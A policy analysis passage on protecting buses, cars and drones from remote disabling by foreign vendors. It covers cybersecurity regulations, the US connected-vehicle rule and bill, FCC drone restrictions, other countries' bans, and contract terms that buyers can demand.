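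ISO/SAE 21434 is a 2021 engineering standard that many manufacturers use to meet Regulation 155. Under the standard, engineers list what could go wrong in each component, rate the harm and the difficulty of the attack, and choose protections. They do this from the first design until the vehicle is scrapped. The standard does not prescribe particular technologies, such as a one-way gateway or a second signature.

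Regulation 155 requires the authority or its technical service to test a sample of the protections on a vehicle, so Indstøy and Tjomsland slightly overstate the problem when they describe vehicle cybersecurity approval as certifying a process without testing the result. However, those tests only confirm that the documented protections exist and do not include a search for undocumented functions.

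Regulation 155's list of threats includes staff who abuse their privileges and intruders who attack vehicles through the manufacturer's servers, so a certified company should be able to stop one dishonest engineer. It is much less likely to stop an order from its own management or government, because the same company assesses the risks, holds the keys and runs the monitoring. Regulation 156 likewise protects updates from tampering by others, but it does not protect vehicles from a harmful update written by the manufacturer.

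An authority can withdraw its approval, which is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep selling vehicles but would matter little to one whose country had just gone to war with the buyer's country. EY judged current law on electric bus cybersecurity to be relevant and sufficient, which is reasonable for carelessness and ordinary hacking but not for a wartime order.

### Which safeguard blocks which route

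The table covers each safeguard separately, on the assumption that it works as intended. "Hidden code" means a function in ordinary software already on board.

| Safeguard | Remote command | Hostile update | Vendor closes its servers | Hidden code | Learned backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the SIM card | Blocked, unless there is another radio link | Blocked over the air, not in a workshop | No help | Helps only if a mobile message sets it off | No help |
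| One-way gateway | Blocked | Blocked over the air, not in a workshop | No help | Helps only if a mobile message sets it off | No help |
| Holding updates | Blocked only if someone also stops commands | Catches crude sabotage | No help | No help | No help |
| Operator's signature | Blocked only if commands need it too | Blocked if the operator refuses to sign | No help | No help | No help |
| Local servers | Blocked if vehicles obey no others | Blocked only if updates also go through them | Service continues | No help | No help |
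| Source code and reproducible builds | Buyer can remove the command | Inspectors can read the changes | Buyer can maintain the software | Inspectors can search for it | Little help |
| Separate stop or manual control | Limits the effect | Limits the effect | Lets a human move the vehicle | Limits the effect | Limits the effect |

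## Import bans and purchasing rules

Few operators can inspect a vendor's software thoroughly, but a government can decide which vendors may sell in its market. The United States has gone furthest in restricting vendors, with separate rules for cars and drones.

### The American rule on connected cars

On 14 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule against Chinese and Russian technology in cars' vehicle connectivity systems and automated driving system software. The vehicle connectivity system is the hardware and software that link the car to the outside world, such as the telematics unit, the mobile modem and the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules.

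According to BIS's guide *Connected Vehicles*, the software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts that have no model year. From model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese or Russian control also cannot sell connected cars in the United States, even if they are based elsewhere. Carmakers usually begin selling a model year in the calendar year before it, so the software ban already affects new cars.

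The rule covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). A full-size city bus weighs well over twice that, so the rule would not have kept out the Yutong bus that Ruter tested. It also leaves out heavy trucks, which an army needs more than cars when it mobilises.

The software ban also excludes firmware, which the Bureau defines as software whose main purpose is to control, configure and communicate with a particular hardware device. A carmaker can therefore still fit a Chinese modem that runs its maker's own firmware until the hardware ban starts. That ban should close most of the gap from the 2030 model year. But the controllers for the motor, brakes and battery seem to stay outside the rule even then, because they neither connect the car to the outside world nor automate its driving. An attacker would normally need the modem to send these controllers a command, but a trigger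 hidden in their firmware could act on a set date without one.

The rule also exempts software components that a supplier delivered before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters them afterwards. The exemption is a reasonable compromise, since carmakers could hardly rewrite all their old code at once. The condition on later changes stops the original supplier from sending a hostile update, but a function already hidden in the old code can stay there.

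Enforcement starts with a yearly declaration of compliance, which importers and carmakers send to the Bureau with basic information about their suppliers. The Bureau has also issued three general authorisations, which allow certain imports without individual permission. The first covers cars for display, testing or research, and cars brought in for up to a year for repair or racing. The second covers cars and parts that a company imports temporarily and then exports for sale.

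The third authorisation could matter much more. It allows Chinese or Russian hardware and software if both the product and its supplier appear in an Approved Supplier Registry, which the Bureau had not yet published when it announced the authorisation. The registry would replace part of the nationality-based ban with a list of vetted products, and its value would depend on how well the Bureau vets them.

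### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

A later administration could withdraw the rule, and President Trump said in January 2026 that Chinese carmakers were welcome to build factories in the United States. Senators Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, want to put a broader ban into law. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved their Connected Vehicle Security Act on 22 July 2026.

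That version would have barred any carmaker in which Chinese owners together held more than 15%, including Mercedes-Benz. The Chinese state-owned carmaker BAIC holds 9.98% of Mercedes, and Li Shufu, the chairman of Geely, holds 9.69%, for a total of 19.67%. Mercedes employs 5,800 people at its plant in Alabama. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, warned that the bill would struggle to become law unless its sponsors narrowed it.

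On 2 December the sponsors announced a deal between the two chambers. *paultan.org*'s *US lawmakers agree on bill to ban Chinese cars* (2026) describes the new text, which raises the limit on Chinese stakes to 20% until the end of 2029 and then lowers it to 15%. The Chinese stakes in Mercedes would be a third of a percentage point below the first limit. From 2030 the company would need a waiver, which the Commerce Department would have to grant if the stakes were passive and the company posed no security risk. Congress could overturn the waiver.

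| | Rule of January 2025 | Bill as agreed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, Russia | China, Russia, North Korea, Iran |
| Connectivity and driving software | From model year 2027 | From model year 2027 |
| Connectivity hardware | From model year 2030 | From 1 January 2030 |
| Battery monitoring electronics | Not on the Bureau's hardware list | From model year 2032, or as late as 2034 |
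| Vehicles over 10,000 pounds | Not covered | Import ban from 2027, other bans from 31 December 2032 |
| Chinese stake that bars a carmaker | No fixed percentage | Over 20%, then over 15% from 2030 |

Neither chamber had voted on the agreed text by 6 December. The House schedule listed a vote between 9 and 11 December, under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. The sponsors hope the Senate will then pass the bill by unanimous consent. Slotkin has said that 99 senators are believed to support it, with Rand Paul the only doubtful one, according to Claims Journal's *Mercedes-Benz, UAW Back Revised Legislation to Ban Chinese Vehicles in US* (2026). If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The ban would last 15 years, and Commerce could extend it five years at a time.

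The bill would address some of the rule's largest gaps. It would extend to buses and trucks, though slowly, and it would cover battery electronics, the part of the Yutong bus that worried Ruter. The April text of the U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026) also counts any AI model that directly controls an automated driving system as software, so a Chinese supplier couldn't argue that a neural network's weights are just data.

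That April text also lets Commerce prohibit individual transactions that threaten security, and it defines a transaction to include software updates and data transmission. If the final law keeps this wording, Commerce could order a Chinese supplier to stop updating cars that Americans already own. Those cars would then miss security fixes unless someone else could write and sign them.

The ownership limits are a poor measure of who can control a car. A shareholder with 10% of Mercedes does not hold its signing key. Geely owns most of Volvo, but Commerce authorised Volvo in May 2026, and the bill would let it keep that authorisation beyond 2030 because it has built cars in South Carolina since 2018 and sold them in the country for much longer. Polestar, its sister brand, received no authorisation and will leave the American market after model year 2027. Volvo's long history of American production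 is not a good technical reason to trust it, though Commerce may have had others.

### Every foreign drone

The drone rules treat nearly all foreign countries alike. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-made drones to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. It also added key parts made abroad, such as flight controllers, radios, navigation systems, batteries and motors. The FCC notes that it identified this equipment by where it was made rather than by who made it.

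The FCC could not decide this by itself. Security agencies convened by the White House made the finding on 21 December, and the law required the FCC to follow it. PetaPixel's *The FCC Is Weighing a Retroactive Ban on DJI Drones* (2026) attributes DJI's listing to the agencies' failure to carry out an audit that Congress had ordered. DJI would have been listed automatically if there had been neither an audit nor a finding, but the FCC's notice relies on the agencies' finding. *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban* (Cole, 2026) reports that DJI and its Chinese competitor Autel have asked the FCC to reconsider, and that the Pentagon opposed their requests in November.

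Most wireless devices need an FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them. Equipment on the Covered List cannot get a new authorisation, but existing models stayed legal because the listing did not cancel authorisations that the FCC had already granted. The FCC (2025) said in a fact sheet that shops could keep selling approved models and owners could keep flying their drones. The models that stayed on sale therefore include the ones that DJI already knows how to update and has sold in large numbers.

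The FCC has since exempted toy drones of up to 150 grams, drones on a Pentagon list called Blue UAS, and drones assembled in the United States with at least 65% American components by value. The last two exemptions run until 1 January 2028. A foreign manufacturer can also get conditional approval if the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security finds that its product poses no unacceptable risk and accepts its plan to move production to the United States.

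Share by value is a poor test of whether a vendor can control a drone remotely, because a cheap part can control the whole aircraft. For example, a $200 flight controller makes up only 2% of the value of a drone with $10,000 worth of parts. Moving assembly to Ohio also does not change who writes the firmware.

### The proposal to withdraw older models

In October 2025 the FCC gave itself the power to ban further imports and sales of listed equipment that it had already approved. It first used this power on older equipment from companies such as Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision. It proposed that ban in March 2026, adopted it in June and put it into effect on 16 July.

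Five days later the FCC (2026) proposed to do the same to "military-grade" foreign drones. A drone would count as military-grade if it met any one of seven tests:

- it weighs 55 pounds (25 kg) or more at take-off
- it can spray pesticides or similar substances
- it has a thermal camera
- it has lidar, which measures distance with a laser
- it is a docking station, where drones land and recharge
- it is specially designed to carry military equipment
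- it can fly in a coordinated swarm, including for light shows

The proposal was officially published later, on 3 August, which is why people often call it the August proposal. Owners could keep using the drones they already have, and federal agencies could still buy the affected models. DJI objected that the definition would cover drones that farmers, firefighters and search teams use every day. It also warned that replacement parts could become hard or impossible to get. If so, the ban would gradually ground some existing drones, much as a supplier's refusal to send parts would.

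The FCC does not appear to have made a final decision. It received more than 3,800 comments before the deadline in early September, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026). On 1 December, Timm still described the measure as a proposal in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (2026). Digital Camera World's *DJI drone ban* reported after the November elections that most popular models were still on sale. A separate 17 July proposal aimed at older equipment from DJI and several lesser-known companies also seems to be pending.

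Since 3 September, importers have generally paid an additional tariff of 100% on heavy drones, docking stations and drones with thermal cameras, and 25% on most other drones, according to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*. These tariffs raise the price of a DJI drone but don't limit what DJI can do with it after the sale.

### What armies may buy

The US military restricted its own purchases years before the FCC acted. A 2019 defence law forbids it to buy drones made in China, or drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or certain other parts. Blue UAS is a list of drone models that reviewers have checked and that military units may buy. Contractors cannot deliver drones from companies on a federal list of banned foreign suppliers, or use such drones in their work for the government.

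A list of approved models gives a buyer more assurance than a list of banned companies, because someone has examined the product. But the list is slow to update, and an approval becomes less reliable each time the manufacturer changes a part or the firmware.

India has a similar ban but a harder supply problem. Reuters reported in August 2023 that India had barred makers of military drones from using Chinese parts. Officials had told manufacturers they would not accept important components from countries that share a land border with India. The founder of one Indian drone company told Reuters that 70% of the goods in the industry's supply chain came from China.

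In early 2025 India's defence ministry cancelled three contracts for 400 army logistics drones because they contained Chinese parts. The contracts, worth about 2.3 billion rupees (some $27 million), covered 200 medium-altitude, 100 heavy and 100 light drones, many of them meant for the border with China. The ministry acted before the army depended on the drones, when cancelling was least disruptive. But a written ban had not kept Chinese parts out of the bids, and some army units were still asking for Chinese components by name in tenders despite the ban.

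### Europe, Canada and the barracks gate

The European Union has kept its market open to Chinese cars, apart from extra tariffs on electric ones. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict "high-risk suppliers" in 18 critical sectors, including connected vehicles and drones. After assessing the risks in a sector, the EU could require companies to stop using certain suppliers' equipment in the sector's most sensitive parts. This would be slower than the American ban but could be much narrower, for example by keeping Chinese modems out of buses without banning the buses themselves.

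Canada, by contrast, agreed in January 2026 to admit 49,000 Chinese-built electric cars a year at a tariff of 6.1%, after charging an extra 100% since 2024. The quota is under 3% of Canada's yearly car sales and about 0.2% of the cars on its roads. Its main purpose was to settle a trade dispute, but it also limits the danger, because at that rate it would take many years for the cars to become numerous enough to block a city. It doesn't restrict what the manufacturers can do to each car.

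Armed forces have acted faster than trade ministries, but their rules cover a much smaller area. In February 2026, Poland's army barred Chinese-made cars from its protected sites. It also restricted other cars that can record location, images or sound, unless the driver turns those functions off. Britain's Ministry of Defence has stricter rules at some sites, and in 2025 newspapers reported that staff at one air base had to park cars with Chinese components at least two miles away. Israel's army began to withdraw about 700 Chinese cars issued to officers.

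These measures, like Kadena's ban on BYD vehicles and China's own restrictions on Teslas, mainly guard against spying. Parking a car far from a base keeps it from filming the runway, but its maker can still stop it from starting when its owner has to report for duty. Israel's decision does more to address remote disabling because it replaces cars that the army itself relies on.

### Where the bans leak

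The 2025 vehicle rule exempts cars already on the road, and the FCC's measures let owners keep flying their drones. These exemptions matter little for cars in the United States, because tariffs had already kept almost all Chinese brands out. They matter more for drones, and a similar exemption would matter a great deal in Europe, where millions of Chinese cars are in use.

A European ban would work by preventing growth in Chinese brands' share of the cars on the road. If a country replaces a fifteenth of its cars each year and Chinese brands hold 15% of sales, that share rises by about one percentage point a year. Starting from the upper bound of 3% for Norway, it would reach about 13% in ten years. In the Manhattan model, that is enough to break up the street network at a traffic density of 100 cars per kilometre in each lane. A ban today would keep the share at 3% or less, but most of the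 existing cars would probably still be running a decade later.

Supply chains also hide who made a part. The "compliant" cameras on the Royal Navy's K3 Scout boats still contacted an address in China. Compliance with a list of banned companies means only that none of those companies made the part, so a part from an unlisted Chinese supplier can still comply.

Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has refused to authorise new devices containing "logic-bearing" parts, such as processors and communication chips, from a company named on its Covered List, if that company could not have got the device authorised itself. Holland & Knight report that the agency declined for now to extend the rule beyond named companies. The FCC's separate listing of foreign drone parts covers only those designed mainly for drones. A general-purpose camera board from an unlisted Chinese factory could therefore fall outside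 both rules.

Some sellers may hide the origin of their products. Mondaq's *FCC Seeks Comment On Limiting Continued Importation And Marketing* (2026) describes the July proposal's list of "white-labeled" devices, which one company makes and another sells under its own brand. According to another FCC fact sheet (2026), the agency has also begun to revoke two authorisations held by Odyssey Robot, a company it accuses of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States.

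sUAS News' *‘Shell game’ exposed* (2026) reports that the FCC proposed to fine ten other companies $25,000 each after they did not answer its questions about possible sales of banned equipment. A busy importer could treat a fine of that size as a cost of doing business. The vehicle bill sets a minimum penalty of $1.5 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation.

The vehicle rules also do not restrict allied and domestic vendors. For Washington, that makes sense as a defense against government orders, because neither Japan nor Germany is likely to order its carmakers to stop American cars. But the rules do not help against an intruder who breaks into the servers of a popular allied or domestic brand. Most of the known wartime cut-offs came from American suppliers, so another country that copied the American list would have no protection from those.

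### The charge of protectionism

Critics say the bans protect American manufacturers more than American security. Reason's *A Bill To Crack Down on Chinese Cars Could Shut Mercedes-Benz Out* (2026) argues that there is little evidence that China is running a spying campaign through cars, and much better evidence that politicians are shielding unions and carmakers from competition. Cruz called the original ownership limit an attempt to hurt Mercedes for resisting a union in Alabama. He also suggested that General Motors had pushed for the limit to weaken a competitor.

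The sponsors are open about their economic motives. In the Select Committee on the CCP's announcement of the deal, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative Debbie Dingell spoke of subsidies, unfair trade and slave labour, and Moreno called Chinese cars "automotive fentanyl". Representative John Moolenaar warned of a security danger from data collection. None of the three mentioned a foreign government stopping cars in a war. The first finding in the April bill concerns jobs and manufacturing, and remote control appears only in the third.

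The best reply is that a politician can have a selfish reason for a sound policy. The lack of known incidents is also weak evidence of safety, since very few Chinese cars are on American roads and a government might be saving its access for a war. But the same reply could justify banning almost any foreign product with a modem, so it is better to check whether each measure fits the danger.

Some of these rules fit the threat well. The bill would bar Chinese carmakers from building cars in the United States as well as importing them. This disappoints workers who want the jobs, but it is right on security grounds, because a car built in Michigan would take updates from the same servers as one built in Shenzhen.

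Other rules don't fit the threat model. The April text classed air bags and seat belts as "vehicle connectivity system hardware", although a vendor cannot use a seat belt to stop a car. It also banned Chinese cars even if their connections had been removed. That could be defended because an inspector could miss a hidden eSIM and a dealer could put the modem back, but banning the car is a very expensive way to deal with a missed eSIM.

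For drones there is a stronger security argument for favouring domestic industry. In December 2025 the agencies concluded that American manufacturers could not meet wartime demand if they relied on foreign parts. Armies need new drones throughout a war, and DJI's suspension of sales to Russia and Ukraine shows that a supplier can stop deliveries. This danger is separate from remote control, however. It is a reason to build factories and stockpile parts, but not to ban sales of a drone model that farmers already use.

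### Nationality or capability

A rule based on nationality depends on who made a product, who owns the maker and which government can give the maker orders, whereas one based on capability would depend on what the vendor can still do to the product after the sale.

In the American debate, "capability" often means what a drone could do in an attacker's hands, rather than what its vendor could do from a distance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, asked the FCC for a "capability-based definition" of military-grade drones that considers payload, sensors and communications (FDD, 2026). The FCC's seven tests mostly measure capability in this sense. A thermal camera, for example, makes a drone better at finding people in the dark but gives the vendor no extra way to disable it. The swarm test is the most relevant to vendor control, because one altered program could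 misdirect many aircraft at once.

A capability rule for buses might require that no remote message can cut the power without the operator's approval, that the bus can run normally for a month without contacting the vendor, and that the operator can refuse any update. A Yutong bus with no mobile connection, like those in Canberra, could meet most of these conditions, while a new European bus with unrestricted over-the-air updates would fail. Unlike a nationality rule, this rule would also limit what an intruder could do after breaking into a friendly vendor's servers.

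Checking the product itself requires inspectors, and a vendor could fool them with a hidden function that stays inactive during inspection. A vendor's nationality is a rough guide to whether it might be ordered to cheat. A customs officer can also check a country of origin much more easily than the contents of a neural network.

Capability rules and country bans therefore suit different parts of a vehicle. A battery link or a mobile modem can be isolated and tested, so for those parts a capability rule for all vendors would probably protect a country better than a ban on one country's products. Nobody can yet reliably test a driving model for learned backdoors. It makes sense to bar vendors that answer to a likely enemy from supplying that model or holding the keys that sign updates. The 2025 American rule, which bans Chinese driving software, comes fairly close to this, while the new bill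 goes well beyond it by banning whole cars.

### What a buyer can put in the contract

A bus company or an army can set its own conditions before it signs a contract, without waiting for such a rule. A cautious buyer could ask for much more than EY recommended to Movia.

The contract should first require the vendor to list every radio and SIM in the vehicle, every remote command it accepts, the countries where the servers are located, and the people or companies that hold the signing keys. If an inspector later found an unlisted modem, the buyer could return the vehicles without having to prove that anyone meant harm.

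The buyer should also have the right to disconnect the vehicle without losing its warranty. The vendor would describe what each update changes, and the operator could test, delay or refuse it. For as long as the vehicle is in service, the vendor would supply security fixes that a mechanic can install by cable. Remote commands that stop the vehicle or prevent it from starting would either be removed or require the operator's own key.

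To prepare for a cut-off by the vendor, the buyer needs spare parts, diagnostic tools and trained mechanics in its own country, as well as source code in escrow and a signing key that the vehicles will accept.

All of this works only if the vendor delivers it before a war. A promise not to misuse remote access gives the buyer almost no protection once the vendor's government orders the vendor to break it, and no court could collect the damages in time. A promise to report such an order helps little more, because the order may be secret. Withholding part of the payment gives the vendor a stronger incentive. On an order of 100 buses at €400,000 each, the buyer could withhold 5%, or €2 million, until the whole fleet had run for 30 days with the vendor's connection off.

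Contracts can also limit how many vehicles one foreign government could stop. Copenhagen's Chinese buses came from several manufacturers, which helps if one of them sends out a faulty update but not if the Chinese government orders them all to stop their buses. A limit should therefore count vehicles by the government that controls the vendor as well as by brand. If no more than a quarter of a 600-bus fleet came from vendors under any one foreign government, that government could stop at most 150 buses. Movia's long contracts would make such a limit slow to introduce, but future contracts could give it the right to demand different vehicles, though this would cost more.

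Large buyers can get such terms more easily than small ones, so towns that need only ten buses each would do better to order together. Private car owners have almost no bargaining power, so only a law can give them the right to refuse an update or disconnect the modem without losing the warranty.
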